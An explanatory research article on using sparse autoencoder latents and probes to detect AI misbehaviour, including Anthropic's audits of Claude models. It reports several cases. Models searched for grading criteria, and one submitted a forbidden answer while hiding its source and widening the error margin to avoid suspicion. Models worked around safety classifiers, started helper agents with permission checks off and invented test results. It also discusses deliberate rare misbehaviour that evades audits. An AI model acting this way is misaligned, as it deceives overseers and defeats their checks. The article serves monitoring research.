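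In the jailbreak tests by Smith and colleagues, where a probe was almost perfect, part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. They trained a second probe on the SAE's reconstructions. It scored less than 0.002 below the original on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 below it on new jailbreaks. The reconstruction error therefore contained some of the information that identified harmful requests in unfamiliar forms.

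The team offers several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly, or it may have latents for misleading cues that work just as well on the training examples. The team guesses that more than one of these explanations is true.

Better training can reduce the problem a little. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced a random 30% of the tokens in the SAE's training text with "..." to stop latents from relying on words that often occur together. On the eight datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, this raised the average score by 1.48% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B, but probes on the original activations still scored higher.

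### Why a probe can find what a dictionary misses

A probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries:

score = w · x + c

A probe can use any direction w in the activation space, whether or not the dictionary has a latent for it. In the earlier three-entry example, a dictionary without a latent for the third axis gives the same latent strengths for (3, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 2), so no classifier based on those latents can distinguish them. A probe with w = (0, 0, 1) can.

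The probe needs labels to find this direction. The simplest probe subtracts the average activation on ordinary examples from the average on examples of the behaviour, and uses the difference as w. Without labels, there is no way to compute the two averages and no reason to choose the third entry over any other direction.

With few labels, the difference consists mostly of chance variation. Suppose activations have 3,584 entries, as in Gemma 2 9B, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the behaviour shifts the activation by 4 along one direction. The simple probe would then do roughly this well on new examples:

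| Labelled examples of each kind | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

Real activations are less random than this, and better probes need fewer examples, but the pattern explains why latents seemed promising for rare behaviours. If the dictionary had a latent pointing in exactly the right direction, its AUROC would be above 0.99 without further training. Ten examples of each kind would usually be enough to pick it out, even from 131,000 latents, because its mean activation would differ between the two kinds by about 4, while the largest chance difference among the other latents would be about 2.

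That advantage depends on the dictionary having a latent dedicated to the concept. The disappointing results with small training sets suggest that many concepts have no such latent, or have one too imprecise to beat a probe.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that the negative results all come from tasks where the researchers already knew the concept, and that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody had thought of. This defence is reasonable, since a probe can't be trained to detect something nobody has labelled. Smith and colleagues had some success of this kind when they learned from a latent for question marks that only their harmless prompts contained questions. But an SAE can only be used to find concepts for which it has latents, so discovery depends even more on what the dictionary contains.

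### Latents in Anthropic's safety audits

Anthropic has used SAEs to look for unwanted behaviour in its own models. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report that accompanies a model's release) listed SAE latents among the tools it had tried in its alignment assessment. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a usual routine that starts from at least one known example. Researchers find a transcript in which the model does something concerning, look for important latents that were active in it, and can then use those latents to search other transcripts.

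For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic applied latents on a larger scale, to transcripts from the model's training:

1. Researchers listed concepts such as deception, cheating on tasks, unsafe behaviour and distress. An automated system found matching latents by comparing pairs of texts with and without each concept.
2. They recorded the highest strength of each latent in each transcript.
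3. They flagged a transcript if this strength was in the top 1% compared with a calibration set.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.
5. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

The later steps are necessary because each latent also flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. If 50 latents fired independently, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag.

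The method found real problems. In one transcript, a latent for strategic manipulation activated while the model searched the computer's files for the criteria used to grade its work.

In a separate investigation, Anthropic used latents to study a case in which it had told the model not to read certain database records. The model searched too broadly, and the results included the answer to its task. It submitted that answer without saying where it came from, and widened the stated margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. Latents for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active as it did so.

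No concerning latents were active when the model wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model saw the answer by accident. This inference is reasonable because latents for cheating fired later in the same transcript, so the dictionary evidently had latents suited to this situation. If none had fired at any point, the model might have been innocent, or the dictionary might have lacked the right latent.

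Active latents can be hard to interpret too. In another transcript, latents for secrecy and breaking a policy fired as the model worked around a safety check. A second tool, which describes activations in words, indicated that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the act of getting around the check and didn't show that the model thought doing so was wrong. In another test, strongly amplifying a latent for unsafe code made the model more likely to stop and refuse.

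This kind of monitoring can catch a behaviour only if someone has listed a relevant concept and the SAE has a latent for it. Anthropic added latents that researchers had noticed in individual transcripts, so the list depends less on guesswork. However, its description of the method does not include an estimate of how many concerning behaviours have no latent.

By September, Anthropic was using a different tool for the same purpose, the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the idea as training Claude to explain its own activations. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an audit that used this tool. In one transcript, the model told a user that a game strategy had won decisively in its test runs. The explanations indicated that it had never run the tests and was inventing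 the result.

A written explanation can describe something that no single latent represents, so a tool that produces one is not limited to a fixed list of labels. But Anthropic warned in the Mythos Preview card that its word-based tool could make up details. The audit of Mythos 5.1 also examined transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so it did not search for problems that left no visible sign.

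### Behaviours that span many tokens

An ordinary SAE encodes the activations of one token at a time, so it is poorly suited to behaviours that develop over a whole answer. Der, Kamath and Thompson instead averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages (*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, 2026). They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

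In one conversation, the assistant wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged SAE had active latents for wrong answers to number puzzles and for stating false figures with confidence. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE included ones for digits and arithmetic, but none for the mistake. An AI judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. However, they were less accurate than ordinary latents for picking out a particular turn from ten (74% against 95%), because ordinary latents often identify specific words.

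Averaging over tokens helps detect a behaviour that leaves a weak trace on many of them. Suppose the behaviour adds 0.2 along one direction on each of 400 tokens, while unrelated details vary independently along that direction with a standard deviation of 1. The behaviour is almost undetectable on a single token, but averaging all 400 keeps the 0.2 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, which makes the behaviour easy to detect.

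Averaging can instead hide a brief behaviour. If a model plants a fault using 5 tokens of a 1,000-token answer, and the behaviour raises the value being averaged by 2 on each of those tokens, the average rises by only 0.01. Unrelated details still make the average vary by about 0.03, more than this rise. A safety team would therefore want both kinds of SAE.

The same experiment shows that a dictionary can do badly on inputs it wasn't trained on. The ordinary SAE failed to reconstruct 16% of the squared length of single-token activations but 36% for turn-averaged activations, even though both came from the same model and the same kind of conversation. The turn-averaged SAE failed to reconstruct only 10% for the averages, but on single tokens its squared error was 1.8 times the squared length of the activations, so an output of all zeros would have been more accurate.

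### A leave-one-behaviour-out test

None of these studies measures what an SAE does with a behaviour that is completely absent from its training text. The language-model version of the alpha-cell test would. Researchers could start with a behaviour that is common and fairly harmless, such as agreeing with a user's false claim:

1. Collect several thousand examples, along with matched controls in which the model corrects the same kinds of claim. Check that a probe can separate the two, so that the information is known to be in the activations.
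2. Make two versions of the SAE's training text. Remove every example of the behaviour from one. From the other, remove the same number of similar conversations without the behaviour.
3. Train several SAEs on each version, using different random seeds.
4. Run held-out examples and controls through all the SAEs. Measure the reconstruction error, how well the best single latent separates examples from controls, and how many examples set off an alarm that flags 1% of the controls. Choose the best latent and the alarm's threshold on separate data.
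5. Put 10, 100 and then 1,000 examples back into the text, and repeat.

Here are some invented results for the error, as a share of variance:

| SAE's training text | Controls | Examples of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| With the behaviour | 20% | 21% |
| Without the behaviour | 20% | 24% |

Removing the behaviour from the training data raises the error on its examples by 3 percentage points and leaves the error on the controls unchanged. If the best latent also became much worse at detecting the behaviour but the alarm rarely went off, the SAE would be failing silently. If the best latent stayed nearly as good, the dictionary would cover the behaviour without having been trained on it.

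Several seeds are necessary because two SAEs can differ a lot even when trained on the same text. General benchmark scores wouldn't reveal a missing latent. In a comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.719 at classifying texts with a single latent, and the reference SAE, trained on 100 times as much text, scored only slightly higher, at 0.735.

Leakage would be the hardest problem. If a collection contains 20,000 examples of the behaviour and a filter finds 99% of them, 200 remain. Step 5 would at least show how much difference 200 examples make. Researchers would also have to decide whether to remove only examples of the behaviour or also text about it, such as articles on flattery. Trying both would show whether a latent for the topic can substitute for a latent for the behaviour.

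Filtering by what the model writes may not be enough, because a model might represent the option of agreeing with a false claim and then correct the user anyway. The transcript would look like a control, but the SAE could still learn a latent for agreeing from the model's activations. Researchers could use the probe from step 1 to remove activations like these, although this would also remove some unrelated ones.

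The language model would still have learned from text containing the behaviour, just as the atlas model had already seen the cell types that Engelmann and colleagues hid from their classifiers. This is acceptable for studying an SAE trained on a narrower range of text than its model, but it can't show what happens when a model gains a new capability after the SAE was built.

Nobody seems to have run the full test on a language model. Zhang and colleagues came close with images when they hid the tench, and Kissane and colleagues changed the whole type of text. Smith and colleagues did roughly the reverse, adding their probe's training prompts, repeated different numbers of times, to the text used to fine-tune their SAEs. This didn't significantly change detection of harmful intent under new jailbreaks.

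That result is discouraging but hard to interpret. A few thousand prompts may be too few, or random differences between SAEs may have hidden a small improvement. The main obstacle may also have been that harmful intent can't be reduced to a few latents, rather than a lack of examples. Running the test on several behaviours, some simple and some abstract, would help distinguish these explanations.

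Cost shouldn't be a serious barrier. Der and colleagues trained each turn-averaged SAE in about an hour and a half on four GPUs. Ordinary SAEs need more data, but a university lab could probably afford to train dozens of small ones.

### Three ways a behaviour can be missing

The easiest case is when the model already has a capability but the SAE's training text happens to lack examples of it. Refusals were such a case for the SAE trained on web text. Researchers can bring out the behaviour, collect examples, and train either a probe or a better SAE. The leave-one-behaviour-out test measures this case directly.

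Covering a behaviour is harder when it is rare both in the SAE's training text and in what the model does. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or started helper agents with their permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Suppose an SAE trains on 500 million tokens from the monitored completions, each 1,000 tokens long. At most 50 completions would contain the behaviour. If it takes up 100 tokens each time, it accounts for at most one token in 100,000. At that frequency, the threshold measured on Claude 3 Sonnet implies that a dictionary with 100,000 alive latents would have about an even chance of containing one dedicated to the behaviour. However, that threshold comes from named concepts such as chemical elements and may not hold for behaviours.

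A model could also deliberately misbehave on rare occasions. If it did so in one conversation in 100,000, an audit of 4,000 conversations would have a 4% chance of including even one case. Anthropic tested whether its models could deliberately act at a low rate by asking them to take a harmless action 1% of the time. Without a hint about how to do this, Mythos Preview never took the action in 4,000 attempts. When the prompt suggested inventing a random string and using it to decide, the model took the action 18 times.

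Researchers can get more examples of a rare behaviour by instructing or fine-tuning a model to show it, but a model following an instruction to deceive may represent the situation differently from one that deceives unprompted. A latent or probe that works on the staged examples might then miss the real ones, and this failure would be hard to detect with almost no real examples to test on.

The remaining case is a capability that appears only in later models. No choice of training text could have covered it when the SAE was built, because the activations didn't exist yet. An old dictionary may still work if further training reuses features the model already had, as it did with GPT-4o's toxic persona. However, Anthropic found that the effects of individual latents on Mythos Preview's behaviour often changed during its later training, so researchers need to check whether a latent's old meaning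 still holds. To test this case, they would have to train the SAE, then teach the model a new behaviour and repeat the measurements from the leave-one-behaviour-out test.

A model trained from scratch has different internal directions, so it needs a new SAE. That SAE could still lack a feature for a new behaviour if its training text consists of old conversations with weaker models, as LMSYS-Chat-1M does. Including transcripts of the new model's own work, especially long tasks that earlier models couldn't do, would give the SAE a chance to learn that feature.
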